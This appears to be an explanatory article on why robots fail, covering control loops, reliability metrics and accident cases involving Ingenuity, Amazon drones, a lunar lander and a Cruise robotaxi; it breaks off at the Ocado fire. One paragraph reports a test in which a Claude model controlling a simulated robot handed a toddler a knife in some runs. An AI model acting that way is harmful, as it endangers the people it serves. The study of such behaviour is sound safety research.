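# Why small robot errors can have large consequences, and why general-purpose robots are not yet reliable

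## How robots are controlled and how their reliability is measured

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response. Industrial arms have worked in factories since the second half of the twentieth century, mostly in spaces that engineers arranged to prevent unexpected events. Self-driving cars, drones, delivery robots and humanoids work in places that nobody arranged for them, and they meet situations that their designers could not list in advance. A general-purpose robot would also have to do many different physical tasks, in homes and workplaces that nobody had set up for it.

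Roboticists have long found it easier to make a robot do a task once than to make it do the task reliably. In *Planning to Fail*, Stancliff (2009) described the mobile robots of the time as either highly unreliable or very expensive. Most needed a team of graduate students or engineers to look after them before a brief demonstration, and the expensive exceptions included NASA's planetary explorers. Robots can now do far more, but in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) judges that even the most capable controllers trained on data fall well short of human-level reliability.

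### The control loop

When a robot arm picks up a cup from a table, cameras photograph the table, sensors measure the angle of each joint, and a force sensor in the gripper measures how hard the fingers press. None of these readings directly gives the cup's position, so a program works it out by combining the newest readings with earlier ones. The result is the state estimate, the robot's running calculation of where it is, how it is moving and what it is touching. The controller uses the state estimate and the goal to choose a movement, such as three centimetres forward and one down, and the motors carry it out. The cameras then photograph the table again with the gripper nearer the cup, and the cycle repeats.

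In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call this the see-think-act cycle. They stress the importance of closing the loop, so that each observation reflects the result of the previous action. If someone nudges the cup, the next image shows its new position and the arm adjusts. Without that feedback, the arm would reach for the old position and miss.

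The same loop turns a wrong reading into a wrong movement. If glare shifts the estimated position of the cup by two centimetres, the motors follow the estimate and the fingers push the real cup over. Leveson writes in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that accidents involving computers usually follow this pattern, in which the controller issues a command suited to a different situation from the one that exists.

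The parts of the loop run at different speeds. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a small drone's software processes camera images about 30 times a second and plans a path about 10 times a second, but may update its three-dimensional map only twice a second. The flight controller adjusts the motors around 200 times a second, using motion sensors that can deliver 1,000 readings a second. The map can therefore be half a second out of date when the planner uses it, and in that time a drone flying at 10 metres a second travels 5 metres.

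### Hand-written and learned controllers

An engineer who writes the cup-grasping controller by hand breaks the job into parts. One program finds the cup in the image, a second calculates a grip, a third plans a path that keeps the arm clear of the table, and a fourth drives the motors and closes the fingers until the force reaches a set value. If the arm knocks the cup over, the engineer can compare the estimated position with the real one and find the part that failed.

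A robot controlled by fixed rules can fail when it meets something the rules don't cover, such as a glass cup that hardly shows in the image or a paper cup that the preset force crushes. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, lists more general problems with this approach: errors accumulate from one part of the pipeline to the next, simplified equations describe physical contact poorly, and the approach suits factory lines better than houses.

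A learned controller, which researchers call a policy, is a program that engineers train on data instead of writing its rules by hand. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. It takes in camera images, joint angles and often a written instruction, and produces movements. It may handle glass and paper cups equally well if the training data included enough of both. When it fails, engineers have no written rule to check. Agia writes that it is hard to establish why a learned controller succeeds or fails, and that current ones remain sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, and even the phrasing of the instruction.

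Many learned controllers also take in sensor readings less often than they direct movements. In the scheme that Agia describes, the controller produces a short sequence of movements from one set of readings, and the robot carries out the first few before the controller takes in new readings. If the cup slips in between, the robot briefly continues as if it had not slipped.

Few robots use purely one kind of control. Gammelli and colleagues describe a spectrum from structured pipelines to single networks that map sensor readings directly to actions. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an arrangement that many humanoids share, in which one model makes a high-level plan and another turns it into low-level commands.

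Engineers train learned controllers in two main ways. In imitation learning, the controller learns to copy recorded human demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the cup task by remote control many times, and training adjusts the controller until it gives similar movements for similar readings. In reinforcement learning, the robot (often a simulated one) attempts the task itself, a scoring rule rewards good outcomes, and training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) notes that imitation learning avoids the need to design a scoring rule and much of the trial and error. It also reports that reinforcement learning is increasingly used to adapt general controllers that have already learned from broad data, rather than to train single-task controllers from scratch.

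A robot foundation model is a large learned controller that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Xiaomi (2026) trained one, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, on 100,000 hours of object-handling recordings that came from more than 1,700 settings and were not tied to any particular robot body. The company then continued training it on a smaller collection that included over 7,200 hours from real robots in homes, doing jobs such as tidying a sofa and sorting a shoe cabinet. Many robot foundation models take in images and text and output movements, and researchers call these vision-language-action models.

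In late 2026 general-purpose language models, which were not designed for robots, overtook specialised robot models on some tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes how such a test can work. Each model practised ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, five times each, and kept only the notes and code it had written. The testers then scored it in new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A model that writes its own control code is hard to classify as either a written or a learned controller.

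### Errors, failures and harm

An error is a wrong reading, estimate or movement, while a failure is an outcome in which the robot does not do its task, or does harm. If the state estimate places the cup three millimetres from its true position, that is an error, but the robot can still pick up the cup if its gripper opens wide enough to allow for the difference. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues draw the same distinction for computer systems in general in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They call the cause of an error a fault, which might be a scratched lens or a mistake in the code. They note that many errors never cause a failure because they don't affect the system's external behaviour.

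Measuring reliability requires someone to decide what counts as a failure. A robot that delivers a cup of tea upright but half empty has succeeded if its task was to move the cup, but not if it was to serve the tea. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the United States standards institute, leaves the definition of failure to the reliability engineer and the customer. Two laboratories that define failure differently can therefore correctly report different figures for the same behaviour.

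Reliability and safety are separate properties. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A warehouse robot that halts every ten minutes because dust interferes with its sensors is unreliable, but it may be safe if standing still is harmless where it halts. A kitchen robot that serves 9,999 cups of hot tea correctly and pours the next one over a child is very reliable but dangerous. Safety also depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Leveson gives the example of a gun that works equally well in two places but is safe when fired in an empty desert and unsafe when fired in a crowded shopping mall.

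*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A score that counted only whether an object reached a person would miss this harm. The researchers designed the situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the 30% does not estimate how often a household robot would do this. The models nearly always behaved well when given text descriptions of the same situations.

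### Measures of reliability

The most common metric in robotics research is the success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model from November 2026, took a hanging cup down and set it on a table in 75% of attempts. This was a large improvement on the 29% achieved by an earlier model used as a baseline, but it still failed in one attempt out of four. These figures come from *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

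A success rate doesn't measure how often a robot fails over time. The failure rate, which engineers write as λ (lambda), is the number of failures per hour of work. Some authors also use "failure rate" for the share of attempts that fail, so the unit is worth checking.

For robots that work alongside people, a more practical measure is the mean time between interventions, the average working time between occasions when a person has to help, correct or restart the robot. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) calculates it by dividing the length of a run by the number of interventions, counting one whenever the robot exceeds a task's time limit or an operator has to stop it. In an hour of continuous logistics work, a humanoid with the company's controller completed 124 tasks and averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions. That implies about 26 interventions in about 150 attempts, which agrees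 with the company's reported success rate of 82.7%. Even at that success rate, a person who must step in every two and a quarter minutes has little time for other work.

How long each intervention lasts also matters. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports field surveys in which the forest robots navigated by themselves for more than 90% of mission time, and most interventions meant less than 20 seconds of manual driving. Availability takes the length of stoppages into account. It is the share of time for which a system is ready to work, or

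availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair).

A robot that fails every 100 minutes and needs one minute of help is available 99% of the time. If it has to wait an hour for a technician, its availability drops to about 63%.

Reliability also has a mathematical definition: R(t) is the probability that a system works for a time t without failing. If the failure rate is constant,

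R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, another page of the handbook, works an example with λ = 0.01 per hour, which gives a mean of 100 hours. The chance of failure within those 100 hours is 63%, so only 37% of such systems last as long as the average. Half have failed by about 69 hours.

The formula assumes that the next hour is as risky as the last. NIST recommends it for the long middle stretch of a product's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. In another example from the handbook, a fuel pump whose failure rate rises with age has about a 30% chance of failing within 4,000 hours of use. A constant-rate model with the same average life would overestimate that chance at about 43%, because it overstates the risk of failure early in the pump's life.

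Robots with learned controllers can depart from a constant failure rate in other ways. The rate can jump when the afternoon sun reaches the table or a supplier changes the packaging. Failures can also come in runs, since a cup that the robot has knocked over is harder to grasp than one standing up (an instance of compounding error). Tommoro Robotics found in early experiments that the performance of controllers with high success rates on single attempts could deteriorate rapidly when the task was repeated without a fresh start. Assuming a constant rate is a reasonable first approximation for steady work in steady conditions, but it is a poor one for a robot's first week in a new building.

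### From success rate to time between failures

To turn a success rate into a time, one needs the pace of work. At 600 attempts an hour, or one every six seconds, a success rate of 99% means six failures an hour, one every 10 minutes on average. In general,

mean time between failures = time per attempt ÷ (1 − success rate).

The last column of the table applies R(t) to an eight-hour shift of 4,800 attempts, assuming each attempt carries the same independent risk.

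| Success rate | Failures per hour | Mean time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 10 minutes | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 100 minutes | about 0.8% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | about 17 hours | about 62% |

Each additional nine in the success rate makes failures ten times rarer, but even at 99.99%, more than a third of shifts include at least one. The times count only hours at full pace. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot handling, warns that 600 opportunities an hour is theoretical and calculates real output from the number of correctly completed products over the whole observed time. If each failure halts the line for a minute, the robot loses ten attempts in addition to the one that failed.

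A success rate can be converted into a time between failures only if the pace of work is known. In the autumn of 2026, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models sorted metal car brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a success rate of 96%. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the company did not disclose the duration of the task, the number of trials or the pace of the line. At 600 attempts an hour, a 96% success rate would mean a failure every two and a half minutes on average; at 60 an hour, every 25 minutes. The number of trials also matters, because it takes many trials to show that failures are rare.

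Percentages leave many questions unanswered, so researchers also use other kinds of evidence. Accident investigators reconstruct single events in detail, but a few accidents are not enough to calculate a rate. Theorists calculate how errors grow under stated assumptions, and experimenters test real controllers, usually in tidier places than a home. Engineers analyse what a safeguard can catch. Records from robots at work cover injuries, faults and recalls, but often omit the hours of trouble-free operation needed to calculate a rate. To estimate how far robots are from all-purpose work, researchers mainly use reviews of the tasks robots can do now and forecasts, which rest partly on judgment.

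## Accidents that began with a false reading inside the machine

In May 2021 a helicopter on Mars began to swing violently in mid-flight. In April 2023 a lunar lander ran out of fuel about five kilometres above the ground, and in December 2024 two delivery drones in Oregon switched off their motors in the air. All four machines flew themselves, and investigators traced each incident to a wrong value in the navigation software. The motors and structures had worked. No investigator blamed a learned controller, so the cases suggest that a control loop can have these weaknesses whether engineers write the controller or train it.

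### A lost image on Mars

Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter, flew 72 times on Mars between April 2021 and January 2024. Nobody could steer it from Earth because signals took at least five minutes to travel between the planets (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025, *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow*). Its own software kept it close to a route of waypoints.

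The helicopter Ingenuity relied heavily on motion sensors, which measured its acceleration and rotation, to estimate its position. Software adds up the accelerations to get a speed, then adds up the speeds to get a position, so a small sensor error causes a position error that grows over time. For instance, a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts the estimated position by 18 metres after one minute (half the acceleration error times the square of the time). To limit this drift, Ingenuity also carried an altimeter and a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second.

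A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merged these sources. In the simplest case its main step is

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction),

where the gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the new measurement gets. At 0 the measurement has no effect, and at 1 it replaces the prediction entirely.

In NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains how the software used the camera's pictures in this calculation. It used each picture's timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples from earlier pictures should appear at that moment. It then compared the prediction with where they did appear, and used the difference to correct its estimates of position, speed and tilt.

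The plan for the sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, was to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres at 4 metres per second, and then fly two shorter legs before landing. About 54 seconds into the flight, towards the end of the long leg, a glitch in the image pipeline lost a single picture. Losing one picture out of 30 a second would have mattered little on its own, but the glitch also left every later picture with a wrong timestamp.

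A small example shows how a timing error becomes a position error. Suppose that each later picture carried the timestamp that belonged to the one before it, an error of a thirtieth of a second. In that time the helicopter covers about 13 centimetres:

position error = speed × timing error = 4 m/s × 1/30 s ≈ 0.13 m.

The helicopter moves 27 centimetres between the last good picture and the next one to arrive, but the software predicts only 13 from the timestamp. The software therefore places the helicopter 13 centimetres ahead of where it should be and may also overestimate its speed. The controller tilts the helicopter back to slow it down. Because the helicopter had been on course, this correction makes it deviate.

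Tilting then adds another error. If the helicopter is tilting at 20 degrees per second, it turns by two thirds of a degree in a thirtieth of a second, which moves the camera's view of the ground by about 12 centimetres from a height of 10 metres. The error reverses when the helicopter swings the other way, so it is never a steady offset that the software could correct for.

The real flight fits this pattern. Grip writes that the software kept correcting the estimates for errors that didn't exist. The helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees, with large control movements and spikes in power use, and it kept swinging through the two remaining legs. It still landed undamaged, within about 5 metres of the intended spot.

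Grip gives the stability margin as one of two main reasons Ingenuity survived. This margin is the amount of error or delay that a feedback loop can tolerate before its corrections make the swings grow without limit. Engineers had given Ingenuity a wide margin, which explicitly covered timing errors, and none of the first five flights had fully needed it. The margin helped only because the rotors, the power supply and the motors that tilted the blades could all meet the extra demand.

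The other reason was that the software stopped using camera images in the last part of the descent, so that its motion estimate would stay smooth. Roumage and colleagues put the changeover at a height of one metre and explain that dust from the rotors could mislead the camera and the altimeter. Without the images, the false corrections ended, and the helicopter stopped swinging, levelled out and touched down at its normal speed. Motion sensors alone are accurate enough for so short a time, because the acceleration error that puts the position estimate off by 18 metres in a minute puts it off by only 2 centimetres in two seconds. Engineers had chosen this design to solve other problems, but it happened to remove the faulty input when a wrong tilt would have done the most damage.

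The sequence of events is well established from the helicopter's flight data, but the reason for the lost picture is less certain. NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021) offers the hypothesis that capturing 13-megapixel colour photographs occasionally overloaded the processor, so that the pipeline dropped a navigation image. The helicopter's team took no colour photographs on the next two flights and prepared a software update to detect and correct wrong timestamps. The update doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because it corrects the timestamps whatever caused the image to be lost.

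### Two drones with the same fault

The helicopter on Mars made many small adjustments based on the wrong reading, and it could recover from each one. At Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, a wrong reading affected a single decision about whether a drone had landed.

The drones were MK30s, Amazon's current delivery model, which has six propellers and weighs about 35 kilograms according to the FAA, the United States aviation regulator. On 16 December 2024, shortly before 10 a.m., the first one dropped its package at a mock house, flew back to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut the power to all its propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). These details come from *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article that ran in Claims Journal and drew on documents from the National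 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents.

The MK30 measured its height with lidar, which times how long a laser pulse takes to reflect from the ground and return. From 66 metres, the round trip takes 0.44 millionths of a second. If the pulse reflects from something half a metre below the drone, it returns over a hundred times sooner, and the calculated height is half a metre. Turning off the propellers is right after a touchdown, because spinning blades endanger anyone nearby, but at 66 metres it makes the drone fall and hit the ground in about four seconds.

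The NTSB gave the probable cause of one drone's crash as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of engine power, according to the database entry reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The agency also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly determined that they had landed, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025).

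Sources disagree about whether rain contributed. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, published about six months later, cites the NTSB's final report as finding no rain in the area that day. The probable cause does not mention rain either. The database entry lists visual flying conditions, but these concern visibility and cloud, so they don't rule out a light shower. The final report deserves more weight than an earlier reading of the documents. If it is right, the update is still to blame for the false height, but what the laser pulses hit, if anything, remains unexplained.

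A second dispute concerns the squat switches that Amazon's engineers left off the MK30. The previous model, the MK27, had two of these metal prongs on its underside, and the ground pushed them in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them.

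Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than the MK27, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design. Amazon may have removed the switches to save weight and cost, as engineers often do with parts that seem redundant. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that the switches also mattered less once Amazon gave up on landing in customers' gardens. The MK30 instead drops its packages from about 13 feet.

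The critics have the better argument about this failure. Nothing was pressing on the underside of the drone at 217 feet, so if the MK30 had used the MK27's voting rule, two working switches would have outvoted the lidar and kept the propellers turning. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't show that the MK27 was safer overall, since switches can stick and drones can crash for many reasons unrelated to landing sensors. But Amazon's repair supports the critics' main point. After the crashes, the company combined several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, and the FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March 2025.

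Amazon continued customer deliveries for a month after the crashes, then suspended them on 17 January 2025 to change the drones' software. It told GeekWire that the Oregon incident was "not the primary reason" for the suspension. The company said it was concerned about a second airborne cause of inaccurate altitude data, dust at its Phoenix-area site, which could produce such errors in extremely rare cases.

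The two crashes were not two separate pieces of bad luck. Both drones ran the new software, at the same place and on the same morning. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause disables several units that people might have expected to fail independently. The probability that two drones both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has).

Suppose a drone falsely detects touchdown on one landing in 1,000. If these failures are independent, two drones landing at the same time will both fail once in a million such pairs. If the failures all come from a condition that affects every drone in the air at the time, then when one drone fails, the other almost always does too, and both fail about once in 1,000. The average failure rate per landing is the same in both cases. Testing one drone at a time can measure that rate, but it can't show how likely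 the drones are to fail together.

After a shared fault brings down one machine, only a quick halt can save the others. In Oregon there were four minutes to order one. Amazon had slightly longer on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona, where two MK30s on delivery flights hit the same crane. According to the NTSB's factual account in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025), ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That day they found no obstruction at about 6:58 a.m., and a construction crew put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet.

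The operator felt the first impact at 9:49. The second drone left the delivery centre after 9:56 and struck the crane at around 9:58. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. No sensor is known to have given a false reading. Both drones flew a route that the morning scan had cleared, but the scan was out of date by the time they took off. The factual account does not establish why the drones' own obstacle sensing failed to prevent the collisions. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The timing supports this at least for the warning system, since news of the first collision did not stop the second flight.

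### A safeguard that rejected correct readings

The MK30 had no independent sensor that could override a bad altitude reading. A lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace had two sources of altitude data, but its software used the wrong one when they differed.

The Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. Like Ingenuity, it carried motion sensors, and its software used their readings to calculate altitude. It also had a laser rangefinder that measured the distance to the ground directly. SpaceNews reports that the calculated and measured altitudes had converged early in the descent. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land. The ground below dropped by about three kilometres, and the rangefinder correctly measured an increase in altitude of the same amount.

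ispace (2023) describes a software filter that rejected any altitude measurement too far from the lander's own estimate. The company's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, said the filter was meant to make the control system more robust against a sensor failure. A broken rangefinder might report a height that was wrong by kilometres, and a lander that acted on it could fire its engine at the wrong time. At the crater rim, the software treated the sudden jump in measured altitude as a sensor failure and rejected the rangefinder's readings from then on.

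A filter of this kind accepts a measurement only if

|measured altitude − estimated altitude| ≤ limit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the software discards any rangefinder reading that differs from its altitude estimate by more than one kilometre. If the estimate is 8 kilometres and the rangefinder correctly reports 11, the software discards the reading, which is the same as setting the gain in the Kalman formula to zero. The estimate stays wrong. After the lander descends another kilometre, the estimate is 7 and the correct reading is 10, so the software discards that reading too. A rule that checks each reading only against the estimate can't detect an error in the estimate, however many correct readings arrive. Ingenuity's software had the opposite weakness, because it kept accepting wrong corrections.

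The lander slowed to less than one metre per second, upright and under full control, as it should have done just above the surface. Its software put the altitude at zero, but the lander was about five kilometres up. The drop at the rim accounts for about three kilometres of the error. The rest may have come from drift in the motion sensors, which the rangefinder was no longer correcting. Descending five kilometres at one metre per second would take 83 minutes, and the fuel ran out long before that. The lander then fell freely. A fall from five kilometres in lunar gravity would end at about 127 metres per second, which is consistent with the speed of more than 100 metres per second reported by SpaceNews.

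SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* reports that the crash destroyed a 10-kilogram rover from the United Arab Emirates and a baseball-sized one from Japan's space agency. The explanation comes from the company that lost the lander, but outside evidence supports its last part. Amateur radio observers who tracked the lander's signals independently concluded that it went into free fall, and a NASA orbiter photographed the debris.

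ispace ran many simulations, which should have exposed the problem but did not because the company changed the landing site. The original target was Lacus Somniorum, a lava plain with few craters. It was still the target in February 2021, when the mission passed its critical design review, the point at which engineers settle a spacecraft's detailed design. The company later moved the landing to Atlas Crater. Ujiie said this was to get the most benefit from the mission for the company and its customers. Mehta, who followed the company's briefing, wrote in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace chose the final target only a month before the December 2022 launch.

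Over a plain, a sudden change of three kilometres in measured altitude almost certainly means that the sensor has broken, but it was a normal part of the approach to Atlas Crater. The filter's rule was reasonable for the first site and became dangerous when the site changed, even though the code stayed the same. The simulations used real lunar terrain, but ispace concluded that they had not adequately covered the ground along the new route. Passing them showed only that the software could land on terrain like that in the tests. The American company Draper wrote the software, but ispace accepted the blame and traced the fault to the requirements it had set.

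A safeguard can also err by being too cautious. Before Ingenuity's first flight, a protective timer stopped the helicopter from spinning its rotors up to full speed because the software had broken the timer's strict rules. A workaround left a 15% chance that the team would have to repeat an attempt, until a software update fixed the problem. The helicopter was on the ground, so each false alarm only caused a delay. A lander in its final descent can't wait for engineers to investigate an alarm. Its software must immediately choose which source to use, and either choice can destroy the lander.

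Relying more on the rangefinder would not have solved the problem, because a rangefinder can also go wrong, as it did on the company's next attempt, Mission 2, in June 2025. The company's analysis, ispace (2025), found that valid measurements came late and that the lander could not slow down enough. According to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon*, the ispace team lost contact with the lander 192 metres above the surface, while it was descending faster than planned. The first lander's filter had guarded against this kind of fault, so deleting the filter would have been a poor repair. The software needs a way to tell a broken sensor from unexpected ground, for example by checking the readings against a map of the terrain below.

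## Accidents whose harm spread beyond the machine

The faults on Mars, in Oregon and above the Moon damaged, at most, the machines and what they carried. A robot that works among people or stored goods can do much wider harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged an injured woman along the street. In Andover, England, in 2019, a fire that began on one warehouse robot destroyed the whole building. In 2025, a software update introduced the same flaw into thousands of Waymo robotaxis, and some of them drove past stopped school buses.

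### A robotaxi that moved again after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car was waiting at a red light in central San Francisco. It belonged to Cruise, a company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. As both cars crossed the junction on green, a woman walked across the far side against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

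Cruise (2024) published two investigations it commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline, measured in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
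| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
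| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| +1.78 | The car stops. |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again with the woman underneath. |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop. |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

The Cruise software tracked the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her, and only intermittently afterward. A deep-learning model predicted that she would be clear of the lane before the Cruise car arrived. She was, but the car more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing in front of it. Koopman argues that this conflicts with California's traffic rules, which require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. By 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility.

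When she landed in its lane, the Cruise car was 6.6 metres away and travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres per second. Koopman concludes from Exponent's calculations that braking at that moment would have avoided her completely. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

If the car brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the second term is about 4.2 metres. That leaves 2.4 metres, or 0.3 seconds, for the software and the brakes to respond. The software took 0.53 seconds to send a braking command, and the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her.

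The missed chance to avoid the collision was therefore very small. Exponent was more cautious than Koopman and wrote that the collision may not have been avoidable. It also judged that a human driver would probably have hit her, since a driver can need 1.5 seconds to respond even to an obvious hazard straight ahead.

The more damaging mistake came after the collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over after others. The software used the object's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had made contact. By then, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision and instructed the car to pull over.

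Even so, the car should have stayed put, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds, then pulled forward and reached 7.7 mph.

One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car stopped dragging her only because her body held back its movement, making the left rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software responded as it would to a malfunction and stopped the car. Koopman writes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

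Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them.

### Consequences of the error and of its disclosure

The error added to the woman's injuries, and it also made a recall necessary, because every car in the driverless fleet could have made the same mistake. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. If such collisions happen at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in that distance lies between

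1 − exp(−5/100) ≈ 5% and 1 − exp(−5/10) ≈ 39%.

The crash is therefore compatible with the company's estimate, but a single event can't confirm it.

Cruise's handling of the case did separate damage. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The company planned to play the full video without explaining it. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described what they had missed. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company. Journalists saw only a version that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. Koopman adds that Cruise left the dragging out of the report it had to file within a day with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator.

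On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the pullover and the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By January 2025, GM's robotaxi programme had ended. Cruise had ceased business operations and had no driverless systems on public roads, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) with which NHTSA closed its investigation.

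Quinn Emanuel called the permit suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks poor communication was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The evidence mostly supports them on the suspension, because the department's complaints were mainly about what Cruise had failed to disclose. But the department also objected that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury, so a full account on 3 October might not have prevented the suspension. The end of the business is harder to attribute to poor communication, because it came after both investigations and a robotaxi company can also close for commercial reasons.

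There is also reason to be cautious about Quinn Emanuel's verdict. The firm interviewed no regulators, and the safety of the cars was outside its brief, so it was likely to find the causes in meetings and messages. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions.

### A fire that began on one robot

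The fire in Andover started when an electrical fault, not a controller error, set one robot alight. The important sensing failure was in the building's fire alarm.

Ocado, an online grocer, stored goods in its Andover warehouse in two dense blocks, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Hundreds of robots ran across the top and picked customers' orders. The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that a fault at a battery charging unit ignited a robot's plastic lid at 1:41 a.m. on 5 February 2019.

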